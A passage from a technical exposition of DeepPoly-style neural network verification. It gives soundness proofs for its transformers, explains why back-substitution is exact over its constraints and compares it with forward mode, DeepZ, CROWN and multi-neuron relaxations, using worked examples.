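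The theorem itself is true for DeepPoly's lines, and the repair is short. Let $m$ be the slope of the lower line, which is either $s$ or the chord's slope $c$. Both are positive because $g$ is increasing. The line passes through $(l, g(l))$, so for any allowed $x_i$,

$$x_i \;\ge\; g(l) + m(x_j - l) \;\ge\; g(l) = l_i,$$

since $x_j \ge l$. The upper line passes through $(u, g(u))$ and its slope $m'$ is also positive, so

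$$x_i \;\le\; g(u) + m'(x_j - u) \;\le\; g(u) = u_i.$$

This proof uses two properties that the published proof left out. The slopes are never negative, and the upper line meets the curve at the upper end of the range while the lower line meets it at the lower end. The tighter lines also have positive slopes, but their upper line is above the curve at $u$, so the second inequality fails for them.

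### Max-pooling

For $x_i \leftarrow \max_{j \in J} x_j$, suppose first that the lower bound of $x_k$ is greater than the upper bounds of all the other inputs. At any point of $\gamma(a)$ and for any other input $x_j$,

$$x_j \le u_j < l_k \le x_k,$$

so the maximum is $x_k$. DeepPoly records $x_i = x_k$ and copies its concrete bounds, which satisfies both obligations.

Otherwise, the lower constraint $L_i = x_k$ is valid because $x_k$ is one of the inputs. The upper constraint, the largest of the upper bounds, is valid because every input is at most its own upper bound. The invariant holds because any allowed $x_i$ satisfies $x_i \ge x_k \ge l_k = l_i$, and $U_i$ equals $u_i$.

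The bounds are valid whichever input DeepPoly picks as $x_k$, though a different choice might give a lower $l_i$.

The same two checks work for the sloped upper constraint that Xiao and colleagues use instead of the constant. Let $x_p$ be the input with the largest upper bound, and let $u_q$ be the second-largest upper bound. The constraint never falls below $u_q$, so it is at least as high as every input other than $x_p$. It is also at least as high as $x_p$, because this holds at both ends of $x_p$'s range ($l_p$ cannot exceed $u_q$ here, since the exact case would then apply). Its highest value is $u_p$, so the invariant holds with $u_i = u_p$.

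### Affine steps

For $x_i \leftarrow v + \sum_{j<i} w_j x_j$, both symbolic constraints equal the expression on the right. Together they allow exactly one value of $x_i$ for each point of $\gamma(a)$, the value that the network computes. The transformer is therefore exact, meaning that $T_f(\gamma(a)) = \gamma(a')$.

The invariant takes more work to prove, because $l_i$ and $u_i$ come from back-substitution. Let $b_1 = L_i$ be the first expression in the lower-bound computation, and let $b_2, b_3, \dots$ be the expressions after each round. We claim that each of these expressions is at most $x_i$ at every point $x$ of $\gamma(a')$.

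The proof is by induction. The first expression satisfies $b_1(x) = L_i(x) \le x_i$, because $x$ is in $\gamma(a')$. Now suppose that $b_s(x) \le x_i$, and write

$$b_s(x) = v' + \sum_j w'_j x_j.$$

If $w'_j$ is positive, multiplying $L_j(x) \le x_j$ by it gives $w'_j L_j(x) \le w'_j x_j$. If $w'_j$ is negative, multiplying $x_j \le U_j(x)$ by it reverses the inequality and gives $w'_j U_j(x) \le w'_j x_j$. Either way, the replacement is no larger than the term it replaces. Adding up all the terms,

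$$b_{s+1}(x) = v' + \sum_j \bigl(\max(0, w'_j)\,L_j(x) + \min(w'_j, 0)\,U_j(x)\bigr) \;\le\; b_s(x) \;\le\; x_i.$$

So the claim also holds for the next expression. The last expression is a constant, which DeepPoly stores as $l_i$, so $l_i \le x_i$. The proof for $u_i$ starts from $U_i$ and swaps the roles of $L_j$ and $U_j$.

The ordering of the neurons guarantees that back-substitution ends, because the largest index left in the expression falls by at least one in each round. That index starts at $i - 1$ or lower, so there can be at most $i - 1$ rounds. In practice there are far fewer, because each round removes a whole layer from the expression. For $x_{11}$ in the running example, the largest index goes 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, and the fifth round leaves a constant.

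The induction covers points that no input produces. In the running example, set both inputs to 0, so that $x_3$ and $x_4$ are also 0. The network would then compute $x_5 = x_6 = 0$, but the symbolic constraints allow each of them to be anything from 0 to 1. Take $x_5 = 1$ and $x_6 = 0.5$, which makes $x_7 = 1.5$. The upper expressions for $x_7$ have these values at that point:

| Expression | Value |
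|---|---|
| $x_5 + x_6$ | 1.5 |
| $0.5x_3 + 0.5x_4 + 2$ | 2 |
| $x_1 + 2$ | 2 |
| $3$ | 3 |

The values never decrease, and the last one is at least 1.5, as the invariant requires.

Every replacement in the proof is valid by itself, so the shortcuts described earlier can loosen or tighten the bounds without making them invalid. A verifier can replace some neurons and leave others for later. It can stop at an earlier layer because the invariant already holds for the neurons there. It can also keep the tightest candidate from several layers, since every candidate lower bound is at most $x_i$ and so the largest of them is too.

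(To check back-substitution by machine, *ConstraintFlow* has the programmer write down the same fact, that the current expression never exceeds the neuron, as a loop invariant.)

### From one operation to the whole network

Let the network have $p$ inputs, and let $R_i$ be the set of all lists $(x_1, \dots, x_i)$ that it produces when the inputs range over the box. Let $a_i$ be DeepPoly's abstract element after $x_i$. We want to show that $R_i \subseteq \gamma(a_i)$ for every $i$.

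At the start, the symbolic constraints on each input are its lower and upper limits, so $\gamma(a_p)$ is the input box and equals $R_p$. If the input region has another shape, the verifier can start from a box that contains it, and $R_p \subseteq \gamma(a_p)$ still holds.

For each later variable, suppose that $R_{i-1} \subseteq \gamma(a_{i-1})$. Then

$$R_i = T_f(R_{i-1}) \;\subseteq\; T_f(\gamma(a_{i-1})) \;\subseteq\; \gamma(a_i).$$

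The first inclusion holds because running an operation on a larger set can only give a larger set of results. The second is the soundness of the transformer for that operation. After the last variable, the invariant gives

$$R_n \subseteq \gamma(a_n) \subseteq [l_1, u_1] \times \dots \times [l_n, u_n].$$

The running example has two inputs, and the margin $x_{13}$ is its last variable, so the induction takes eleven steps. DeepPoly stores $l_{13} = 1$. Every input in the box therefore gives a margin of at least 1, and the network predicts class 1 for all of them.

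Only the four transformers in this argument are specific to DeepPoly. *Symbolic Methods to Enhance the Precision of Numerical Abstract Domains* states the same soundness condition for program analysis in general, where the analyser has to solve a system of equations between abstract elements. The condition guarantees that any solution contains all the program's real behaviours. A network has no loops, so one pass is enough to solve the equations.

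Precision doesn't carry over from single operations to whole networks in the same way. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that even if two transformers are each the most precise possible for their own operation, applying one after the other may not be the most precise way to handle both operations together.

### A different definition of soundness

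As mentioned earlier, *ConstraintFlow* defines the set of allowed values using all four bounds. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, write this concretization out in full:

$$\hat\gamma(a) = \{\,x \;:\; l_i \le x_i \le u_i \ \text{ and }\ L_i(x) \le x_i \le U_i(x) \ \text{ for all } i\,\}.$$

*Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* uses the same four constraints. With this definition, every point of $\hat\gamma(a)$ lies within the concrete bounds by construction, so the invariant needs no proof. But soundness now demands more than before. For every $x$ in $\hat\gamma(a)$, the transformer must guarantee that

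$$L_i(x) \le f(x) \le U_i(x) \quad\text{and}\quad l_i \le f(x) \le u_i.$$

So the concrete bounds must enclose the function's values, whereas the original definition requires them to enclose all values that satisfy the symbolic constraints. Both conditions now apply only to $f(x)$, the value that the operation returns, so other values of $x_i$ no longer matter.

With this change, storing 0 for a ReLU with $\lambda = 1$ is sound, because $\max(0, x_j)$ is never negative. The point $(-1, -1)$ from the broken example isn't in $\hat\gamma(a)$, since its second coordinate is below the stored 0. The analysis can then record $x_3 = x_2$ for the second ReLU without excluding anything.

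The argument that Singh and colleagues published in 2019 for sigmoid and tanh also becomes correct without changes under the later definition, although they weren't using that definition. The value to bound is now $g(x_j)$ itself, so the proof can use the equation $x_i = g(x_j)$, and $g(l) \le g(x_j) \le g(u)$ because $g$ is increasing. The informal overview in the same paper describes the concrete bounds as covering the values that a variable "can take", which fits the later definition better than it fits the paper's formal invariant. Zhong and colleagues describe the bounds in the same way.

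The other proofs need little change. They use the old symbolic constraints and the fact that $l_j \le x_j \le u_j$, and every point of $\hat\gamma(a)$ satisfies both. The induction over the network still works with $\hat\gamma$ in place of $\gamma$, so a verifier that stores 0 doesn't produce false proofs. If an element $a$ satisfies the original invariant, then $\hat\gamma(a) = \gamma(a)$, because $\hat\gamma(a)$ is the intersection of $\gamma(a)$ with a box that already contains it.

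The definitions differ in how tight the concrete bounds can be for a given pair of lines. Here are three examples with the input in $[-1, 2]$:

| Operation | Symbolic constraints | Tightest range under $\gamma$ | Tightest range under $\hat\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, $\lambda = 1$ | $x_j \le x_i \le \tfrac23(x_j + 1)$ | $[-1, 2]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| Absolute value | $x_j \le x_i \le \tfrac13 x_j + \tfrac43$ | $[-1, 2]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
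| Sigmoid, tighter lines | $0.204x_j + 0.4726 \le x_i \le 0.204x_j + 0.5274$ | $[0.269, 0.935]$ | $[0.269, 0.881]$ |

*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* adds the rule for absolute value to DeepPoly and stores 0 as the lower bound. This would break the invariant under the original definition, because the lower line allows $-1$. The same paper introduces SymPoly, a certifier that allows any slope from 0 to 1 for the ReLU's lower line and also stores 0. But in the paper's BALANCE Cert, a variant of DeepPoly that needs less computation, the ReLU rule stores $l$ whenever it uses the line $x_j$, as the original does. This is sound under either definition, but looser than $\hat\gamma$ requires.

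The tighter bound can help later neurons. Take the two ReLUs in a row again, with $x_1$ in $[-1, 2]$. Under $\hat\gamma$ the second ReLU is exact, so $x_3 \le \tfrac23(x_1 + 1)$, which gives the correct value of 0 at $x_1 = -1$. Under the original definition the second ReLU is unstable and gets its own upper line, $\tfrac23(x_2 + 1)$. Substituting for $x_2$ gives

$$x_3 \le \tfrac49 x_1 + \tfrac{10}{9},$$

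which still allows $\tfrac23$ at $x_1 = -1$.

Networks seldom apply two ReLUs in a row, and with an affine layer in between, the stored lower bound of 0 can go unused. Let $x_3 \leftarrow 2x_2$ instead, so that the true range of $x_3$ is $[0, 4]$. Back-substitution uses only symbolic constraints until it reaches the inputs, so it replaces $x_2$ by its lower line $x_1$ and returns a lower bound of $-2$ under either definition. To get the exact lower bound of 0, the verifier must stop at $x_2$ and use the stored 0, or compute a lower bound at every layer and keep the largest.

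Singh and colleagues call the original invariant essential for efficient transformers, and *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020) gives a similar reason for it. The ReLU rule is fast because it can look up a range for $x_j$ that holds throughout the concretization, which the later definition also provides. Under the original definition, the symbolic constraints alone also describe the whole set, so a verifier could discard every concrete bound without enlarging it. Under $\hat\gamma$, the concrete bounds can contain information that the symbolic constraints don't, so discarding them could lose precision, though the remaining constraints would still be valid.

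## Why is substituting back to the input tighter than working forward?

In the running example, with both inputs in $[-1, 1]$, the true range of the margin $x_{13} = x_{11} - x_{12}$ is $[1, 3]$. The margin equals $x_5 + x_6 + 1$, and the sum $x_5 + x_6$ goes from 0 (whenever $x_1 = -1$) to 2 (whenever $x_1 = 1$). Back-substitution proves that the margin is positive. Three other methods, using the same network and the same input box, don't:

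| Method | $x_{11}$ | $x_{12}$ | $x_{13}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals all the way | $[1, 7]$ | $[0, 2]$ | $[-1, 7]$ |
| Linear bounds carried forward | $[1, 6]$ | $[0, 2]$ | $[-1, 6]$ |
| Subtracting DeepPoly's output intervals | $[1, 5.5]$ | $[0, 2]$ | $[-1, 5.5]$ |
| Back-substitution from $x_{13}$ | | | $[1, 4]$ |
| True range | $[1, 5]$ | $[0, 2]$ | $[1, 3]$ |

### How each method gets its range

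The first row repeats the earlier interval calculation, which finds each neuron's range from the ranges one layer back.

A better forward method carries linear expressions instead of numbers. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, call it forward mode, and they call back-substitution backward mode. In forward mode, every neuron has a lower and an upper bound written directly in terms of the inputs, and the verifier combines these to get the bounds of the next neuron. With DeepPoly's ReLU lines, the running example goes like this:

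| Neuron | Lower bound | Upper bound | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_5$ | $0$ | $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $x_6$ | $0$ | $0.5x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 1$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $x_7, x_9$ | $0$ | $x_1 + 2$ | $[0, 3]$ |
| $x_8$ | $-0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 1$ | $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1$ | $[-2, 2]$ |
| $x_{10}, x_{12}$ | $0$ | $0.25x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 1.5$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $x_{11}$ | $1$ | $1.25x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 4.5$ | $[1, 6]$ |
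| $x_{13}$ | $-0.25x_1 - 0.25x_2 - 0.5$ | $1.25x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 4.5$ | $[-1, 6]$ |

The ranges match DeepPoly's up to $x_{10}$, but the one for $x_{11}$ is looser.

The two DeepPoly rows also come from earlier calculations. One subtracts the stored output ranges. The other starts from the difference between the outputs, which reduces to $x_9 + 1$, and ends with a lower bound of 1 and an upper bound of $x_1 + 3$.

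### Choosing a bound too early

The three proofs fail because of how they handle $x_{10}$, which feeds both outputs. It cancels only if it is still a variable when one output is subtracted from the other. Before the subtraction, these methods replace it with its lower bound, 0, in $x_{11}$ and with its upper bound, which can reach 2, in $x_{12}$.

Most cancellations are only partial, as with $x_6$ in the bound on $x_{11}$. Suppose a neuron $x_k$ reaches the output by two routes with coefficients $p$ and $q$, and let $g_k$ be the gap between its upper and lower bounds at some point. Backward mode adds the coefficients first, so $x_k$ contributes $|p + q|\,g_k$ to the gap at the output. Forward mode bounds the routes separately, so $x_k$ contributes $(|p| + |q|)\,g_k$. These contributions are equal if $p$ and $q$ have the same sign, but forward mode is looser if the signs are opposite.

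For $x_{10}$, whose coefficients are $+1$ and $-1$, the factors are 0 and 2. The gap between the forward bounds on $x_{13}$ is $1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 5$, and $x_{10}$ contributes $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 3$ of it even though it has no effect on the margin.

Forward bounds get looser with depth. In forward mode, the gap between the bounds at an affine neuron is the sum of the gaps at its inputs, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) notes that the bounds can widen quickly when the weight vectors have norms above 1, as they generally do in feedforward layers. The paper gives this as the reason backward bounds tend to be tighter, as they were in its experiments.

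Forward mode is faster, however. In the network discussed earlier, with ten affine layers of 500 neurons, back-substitution crosses preceding affine layers 45 times, while forward mode makes nine crossings, one for each layer after the first.

### Forward methods that keep the cancellation

Working forward doesn't have to lose $x_{10}$. DeepZ also goes from the inputs to the outputs, and it proves the property. Its zonotopes describe an unstable ReLU with one expression and a new noise term between $-1$ and $1$:

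$$x_5 = 0.5x_3 + 0.5 + 0.5\epsilon_5, \qquad x_6 = 0.5x_4 + 0.5 + 0.5\epsilon_6.$$

Adding these gives $x_7 = x_1 + 1 + 0.5\epsilon_5 + 0.5\epsilon_6$, with range $[-1, 3]$. That range is looser than DeepPoly's, so the next ReLU counts as unstable and gets a noise term too:

$$x_9 = 0.75x_7 + 0.375 + 0.375\epsilon_9.$$

The expression for $x_{10}$ has its own noise term, but the same expression appears in $x_{11}$ and $x_{12}$, so all of it cancels in the subtraction. What remains is

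$$x_{13} = x_9 + 1 = 2.125 + 0.75x_1 + 0.375(\epsilon_5 + \epsilon_6 + \epsilon_9),$$

which lies in $[0.25, 4]$. The lower bound is positive, though not as good as DeepPoly's.

Substituting backwards with the same lines also gives $[0.25, 4]$. This agrees with Singh and colleagues' remark that DeepZ and Fast-Lin have the same precision on feedforward ReLU networks, despite using very different techniques. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, group the two because both bound each ReLU with an upper and a lower line of equal slope.

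The equal slopes make a noise term possible because the gap between parallel lines is constant, so a constant multiple of $\epsilon$ covers it. DeepPoly's lines usually aren't parallel. For a ReLU on $[-1, 2]$, the gap is 1 at the left end and 0 at the right end, so an exact description would multiply $\epsilon$ by an expression in the ReLU's input. That product isn't linear, so the next layer couldn't handle it. DeepPoly can use better lines than DeepZ, but it has to substitute backwards to keep the cancellations.

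### The order of substitution

Going backwards isn't enough if the verifier replaces neurons in the wrong order. Take the expression $x_{11} - x_{12}$ and expand only $x_{11}$:

$$x_9 + x_{10} + 1 - x_{12}.$$

If the verifier now replaces $x_{10}$ by its lower constraint, 0, it gets $x_9 + 1 - x_{12}$. Replacing $x_{12}$ then brings $x_{10}$ back with a coefficient of $-1$, so the verifier has to use the upper constraint for $x_{10}$. The expression becomes $x_9 - 0.5x_8$, then $0.5x_5 + 1.5x_6$, and the lower bound is 0, so replacing $x_{10}$ early makes an otherwise successful proof fail. Substituting $x_{11}$ all the way back to the inputs first gives an even looser lower bound, the $-1$ seen earlier.

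In *ConstraintFlow*, Singh and colleagues describe this as a choice between two ways of traversing the network. Breadth-first search is more precise than depth-first search, but depth-first search offers more opportunities for parallel computation.

The safe rule is to replace the neuron with the largest index first. A neuron's constraints mention only smaller indices, so the contributions from every path to a neuron are added to its coefficient before it is replaced. Xu and colleagues get the same effect on networks of any shape with a counter at each node. The counter starts at the number of later nodes that use the node's value and drops by one whenever the algorithm processes one of them. The node joins the queue only when its counter reaches zero. In the running example, the algorithm reaches $x_{10}$ only after processing both $x_{11}$ and $x_{12}$, and by then the coefficient of $x_{10}$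 is zero.

DeepPoly's formula replaces all the neurons in the expression at once. In a network without skip connections, this is equivalent to replacing them one by one, because the expression contains neurons from only one layer at each step and a neuron's bounds are not written in terms of other neurons in its layer.

### Why the result is exact over DeepPoly's constraints

With the largest index first, back-substitution gives the best bound that DeepPoly's symbolic constraints allow. More precisely, let $e$ be any linear expression in the neurons and let $m$ be the constant left at the end of the lower-bound computation. Then, in exact arithmetic,

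$$m = \min_{x \in \gamma(a)} e(x).$$

By the induction from the soundness proof, no replacement raises the value of the expression, so $m \le e(x)$ at every point of $\gamma(a)$. We still need to find a point of $\gamma(a)$ where $e$ equals $m$.

To build that point, go forward through the neurons in order, starting with the inputs, and choose a value $x_i^*$ for each:

- If the substitution replaced $x_i$ by its lower constraint, set $x_i^* = L_i(x^*)$.
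- If it replaced $x_i$ by its upper constraint, set $x_i^* = U_i(x^*)$.
- If the coefficient of $x_i$ was zero, either value will do.

$L_i$ and $U_i$ use only earlier neurons, so their values are already known. With these values, each substitution replaces a neuron with something equal to it, so the expression's value stays the same all the way back to the input, and $e(x^*) = m$.

We still have to check that $x^*$ is in $\gamma(a)$, which means that $L_i(x^*) \le x_i^* \le U_i(x^*)$ for every $i$. One side is an equality by construction. The other side holds if

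$$L_i(x^*) \le U_i(x^*),$$

and this is where the domain invariant comes in. DeepPoly's two lines for a ReLU are in the right order only within the stored input range. For $x_5$, the lines are $0$ and $0.5x_3 + 1$. At $x_3 = -3$ they would require $0 \le x_5 \le -0.5$, which no number satisfies.

Suppose that $x_1^*, \dots, x_{i-1}^*$ satisfy all the earlier constraints. By the invariant, they lie within their stored ranges. The transformer is sound on those ranges, so $L_i(x^*) \le f(x^*) \le U_i(x^*)$, where $f$ is the operation that computes $x_i$. Hence $L_i(x^*) \le U_i(x^*)$, and $x_i^*$ satisfies both constraints. By induction, the whole point $x^*$ is in $\gamma(a)$. The argument for upper bounds is the same with $L_i$ and $U_i$ exchanged.

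For the upper bound on $x_{13}$, the substitution ended with $x_1 + 3$, which is largest at $x_1 = 1$ for any $x_2$. If $x_2 = 0$, then $x_3 = x_4 = 1$, and the upper constraints give $x_5 = x_6 = 1.5$, so $x_7 = x_9 = 3$ and $x_{13} = 4$. The constraints therefore allow a margin of 4, and no upper bound derived from them can be lower. At the same input, the real network computes $x_5 = x_6 = 1$ and a margin of 3. The excess over the true maximum comes from the ReLU lines, not from the substitution.

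Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, 2020) prove this result for a family of methods that includes DeepPoly, using the same two passes. They also point out the connection to Fourier–Motzkin elimination, the standard way of removing a variable from a system of linear inequalities. It pairs every lower bound on the variable with every upper bound, so the number of inequalities usually grows very quickly. When $x_i$ has one bound on each side, the only pair gives $L_i \le U_i$. In DeepPoly the earlier constraints already imply this inequality, so removing $x_i$ adds no new constraint.

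Their paper also uses the constructed point to tighten the bound. In one small example, DeepPoly's upper bound on the output is 4, and the forward pass finds a point that reaches it. At that point, one ReLU has the value 1.5, although its inputs would make it 0.5. The method looks for another valid upper constraint on that ReLU that excludes the point, replaces the old constraint with it, and substitutes again, which lowers the bound to about 3.83.

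### Never worse than stopping early

Since full back-substitution finds the exact minimum over $\gamma(a)$, it can't do worse than any method that relies on the same constraints. Suppose that the verifier stops at an earlier layer, where the expression is $e_k$, and inserts that layer's stored ranges. At every point of $\gamma(a)$,

$$e(x) \;\ge\; e_k(x) \;\ge\; \min_{[l, u]} e_k.$$

The first inequality holds because each replacement was valid, and the second because $\gamma(a)$ lies inside the box of concrete bounds. The number on the right, which is the bound from stopping early, is no larger than $e(x)$ anywhere in $\gamma(a)$. It is therefore no larger than the minimum of $e(x)$ over $\gamma(a)$, which full back-substitution returns.

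The same reasoning applies to forward mode. If forward mode uses the same ReLU lines, its bounds also hold at every point of $\gamma(a)$, so they can't be tighter than the exact minimum. The reasoning also applies to subtracting the output ranges, which amounts to stopping back-substitution at the first step.

For an affine neuron in a layered network, the concrete bounds $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the exact minimum and maximum of $x_i$ over $\gamma(a)$. The rules for the other operations also give bounds that some point of $\gamma(a)$ reaches. The concrete bounds therefore form the smallest box that contains $\gamma(a)$, and tightening any of them would break the invariant.

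However, the result compares only the final bound with each earlier one, so an individual step can still loosen the bound. In the running example, the upper bound on $x_{13}$ goes from 4 to 5 and back to 4 as the substitution moves towards the inputs. At $x_5 + x_6 + 1$, the stored ranges allow $x_5$ and $x_6$ to be 2 at the same time, which gives 5. That can't happen in $\gamma(a)$, because $x_5 = 2$ requires $x_2 = 1$ and $x_6 = 2$ requires $x_2 = -1$. The stored ranges don't record this conflict, but the last two substitution steps account for it.

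Keeping the tightest candidate from every layer can therefore improve the result only if the verifier stops early or breaks the original invariant.

### The same theorem for CROWN

Minimising a linear expression over DeepPoly's constraints is a linear program. Salman and colleagues observed that having one upper and one lower line per neuron lets one bound the program greedily, layer by layer. This observation did not establish whether a solver could find a tighter bound from the same lines.

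Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019), in *Fastened CROWN*, proved that it can't. CROWN's bound is the optimal solution of the linear program under three conditions:

- Each activation has exactly one lower and one upper line.
- CROWN and the linear program use the same lines.
- Both satisfy a condition called self-consistency.

Self-consistency means that the verifier uses the same lines for a neuron every time it substitutes through that neuron, whichever later neuron it is bounding. DeepPoly is self-consistent because it stores one pair of constraints per neuron and never changes them. The original CROWN is also self-consistent.

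The self-consistency condition does the same job as DeepPoly's invariant. The linear program of Lyu and colleagues constrains each ReLU's input to its computed range, as well as applying the lines. If the verifier computed those ranges with the same lines, the lines already imply the ranges, so the ranges exclude nothing more. If it used other lines, the ranges can exclude points that the current lines allow. A solver would use the ranges to rule out those points, but substitution doesn't use the ranges until the end. Lyu and colleagues found that the two methods gave different bounds when self-consistency failed, even with the same lines.

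(This may explain a difference in wording between two descriptions of back-substitution. Ryou and colleagues describe it as optimising a linear expression over the region that DeepPoly's constraints define, whereas *ConstraintFlow* calls the result an approximate solution to a linear program. It is exact for the original domain on a layered network. With *ConstraintFlow*'s four-bound definition, the stored ranges can carry extra information, and the result may then be only approximate.)

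Avoiding the solver saves a lot of time. When Lyu and colleagues gave each ReLU a second lower line, the theorem no longer applied and they had to solve the linear programs. On a network with seven layers of 100 neurons, they got no result for a single image within 10,000 seconds.

Under self-consistency, replacing a line with one that is tighter across the whole input range never loosens the final bound (a second theorem in the paper). Without self-consistency, the replacement can loosen it. The theorem doesn't help to choose between the lower lines $0$ and $x_j$ for an unstable ReLU, because they cross at zero and neither is tighter across the whole range.

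Back-substitution is exact only relative to the chosen lines, so better lines can still give better bounds. Lyu and colleagues deliberately gave up self-consistency in their method, FROWN, which tunes the lines separately for each neuron it bounds. On a 12-layer sigmoid network for diagnosing faults in electric drives, this raised the average certified radius from 0.078 to 0.151. On small five-layer ReLU networks for MNIST, the $L_\infty$ radius increased by about 6%.

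### When plain intervals win

Still, DeepPoly can give looser bounds than the interval domain. For the ReLU on $[-1, 2]$ from earlier, DeepPoly stores a lower bound of $-1$, while intervals give 0. If the next neuron doubles the output, DeepPoly's lower bound becomes $-2$ and the interval lower bound stays at 0.

This doesn't contradict the theorem. The interval rule uses the fact that a ReLU's output is never negative, which DeepPoly loses by using the other lower line. The bound of $-2$ is the exact minimum over the constraints that DeepPoly kept.

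An interval analysis takes little more computation than running the network, so a verifier can do it alongside back-substitution and keep the tighter bound at each neuron. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues do this in all their propagation methods, including DeepPoly, and they note that this makes their version slightly different from the original.

The combined range is never wider than either range alone, and it is sound under the four-bound definition. But it breaks the original invariant, and back-substitution may then no longer be exact. Here is a small case, with $x_1$ in $[-1, 2]$:

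$$x_2 \leftarrow \max(0, x_1), \qquad x_3 \leftarrow x_2 - 1, \qquad x_4 \leftarrow \max(0, x_3), \qquad x_5 \leftarrow x_2 + x_4.$$

The interval analysis puts $x_2$ in $[0, 2]$ and $x_3$ in $[-1, 1]$, so the verifier records

$$x_1 \le x_2 \le \tfrac23(x_1 + 1), \qquad 0 \le x_4 \le 0.5(x_3 + 1) = 0.5x_2.$$

The constraints on $x_4$ imply that $x_2 \ge 0$, so the smallest value of $x_5$ that they allow is 0. Back-substitution replaces $x_4$ by 0 and $x_2$ by $x_1$, and gives a lower bound of $-1$. This bound corresponds to a point where $x_2 = -1$, and there $x_4$ would have to be at least $0$ and at most $-0.5$, which is impossible. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues miss this case in their proof. They claim that the point they construct automatically satisfies the constraints, but their assumptions guarantee that $L_i$ is below $U_i$ only at points that the network can produce.

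In this example, interval analysis also gives the correct lower bound of 0 for $x_5$, so a verifier can keep the tighter bound without losing precision. In a larger network, narrower ranges can occasionally loosen later bounds because they affect DeepPoly's choice of lines. Suppose interval analysis narrows a ReLU's input range from $[-3, 2]$ to $[-1, 2]$. The area rule then switches the lower line from $0$ to $x_j$. If a later neuron's bound depends on a lower bound for this ReLU's output, substituting past the ReLU now gives $-1$ for that lower bound instead of $0$.

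## How far are DeepPoly's bounds from the true range?

In the running example, DeepPoly's upper bounds are 3 for $x_7$, 5.5 for $x_{11}$ and 4 for the margin $x_{13}$, while the true maxima are 2, 5 and 3. Back-substitution finds the best bounds that the stored constraints allow, so all of this excess comes from the constraints. They lose precision because DeepPoly keeps one lower constraint for an unstable ReLU when two would be useful, and because it bounds each ReLU separately.

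### Dropping a lower constraint

Take $y = \max(0, x) - 0.5x$ with $x$ in $[-1, 1]$. This is just $0.5|x|$, so its true range is $[0, 0.5]$. DeepPoly's upper bound is exact, but its lower bound is $-0.5$ with either lower line:

- With $\lambda = 0$, the expression becomes $-0.5x$, which is $-0.5$ at $x = 1$.
- With $\lambda = 1$, it becomes $x - 0.5x = 0.5x$, which is $-0.5$ at $x = -1$.

The triangle relaxation keeps both lines, so $y$ must be at least $-0.5x$ and at least $0.5x$. For any $x$, at least one of these is nonnegative, and the lower bound is exactly 0.

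A slope of $\lambda = 0.5$ would also give 0, since $0.5x - 0.5x = 0$. More generally, if the ReLU input ranges are all fixed, some choice of slopes always matches the triangle relaxation's bound on a given expression. By linear programming duality, the relaxation's best bound is a weighted sum of its constraints, and any weighted average of $x_i \ge 0$ and $x_i \ge x_j$ has the form $x_i \ge \lambda x_j$. This is why tuning the slopes, as α-CROWN does, works so well.

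But the slope that gives the tightest bound can differ from one later neuron to another. DeepPoly stores one lower line for all of them, while the triangle relaxation keeps both the slope-0 and slope-1 lines.

### Bounding each ReLU alone

The triangle relaxation doesn't help with

$$x_7 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2) + \max(0, x_1 - x_2).$$

With both inputs in $[-1, 1]$, the true maximum is 2, but DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation both give 3. At $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, each ReLU outputs 1, but its upper line allows 1.5. The triangle relaxation has the same upper line, and its extra lower constraint doesn't exclude values that are too high. For the same reason, the triangle relaxation leaves the upper bounds on $x_{11}$ and $x_{13}$ at 5.5 and 4.

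A constraint on the two ReLUs together can do better:

$$x_5 + x_6 \le 0.5x_3 + 0.5x_4 + 1.$$

The right side equals $x_1 + 1$. The sum $x_5 + x_6$ is convex in the inputs, so within the input box it is at most the plane through its values at the corners. Those values are 0 where $x_1 = -1$ and 2 where $x_1 = 1$. Adding DeepPoly's two upper lines gives $x_1 + 2$ instead.

The separate lines need the larger constant because they have to hold for every pair $(x_3, x_4)$ in the square $[-2, 2]^2$. That square includes $(2, 2)$, where the ReLUs would add up to 4, but no input produces this pair because $|x_3| + |x_4|$ is never more than 2. The relaxation treats the inputs of a layer's ReLUs as if they could vary independently, which Salman and colleagues list as one of the main sources of looseness.

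This joint constraint alone makes all three upper bounds exact. For $x_{11}$, DeepPoly's substitution had reached $1.5x_5 + 0.5x_6 + 2$. Rewriting this as $0.5(x_5 + x_6) + x_5 + 2$ and using the joint constraint on $0.5(x_5 + x_6)$ gives $x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 3.5$, which is at most 5.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, use an even smaller example, a network that computes $\max(0, x) - \max(0, x)$ with two separate neurons. The output is always 0, and both kinds of loss affect its bounds:

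| Upper or lower bound | DeepPoly | Triangle relaxation | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(0, x) - 0.5x$, lower | $-0.5$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| $x_7$, upper | $3$ | $3$ | $2$ |
| $\max(0, x) - \max(0, x)$, upper | $1$ | $0.5$ | $0$ |

Both losses also loosen the bounds in later layers, because a ReLU's lines depend on the range of its input. Suppose the next neuron computes $\max(0, x_7 - 1)$. With the true range $[0, 2]$ for $x_7$, its upper line would be $0.5x_7$. With DeepPoly's range $[0, 3]$, the upper line is $\tfrac23 x_7$, which allows values up to 1.33 at $x_7 = 2$, where the correct output is 1.

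### CROWN and the other linear methods

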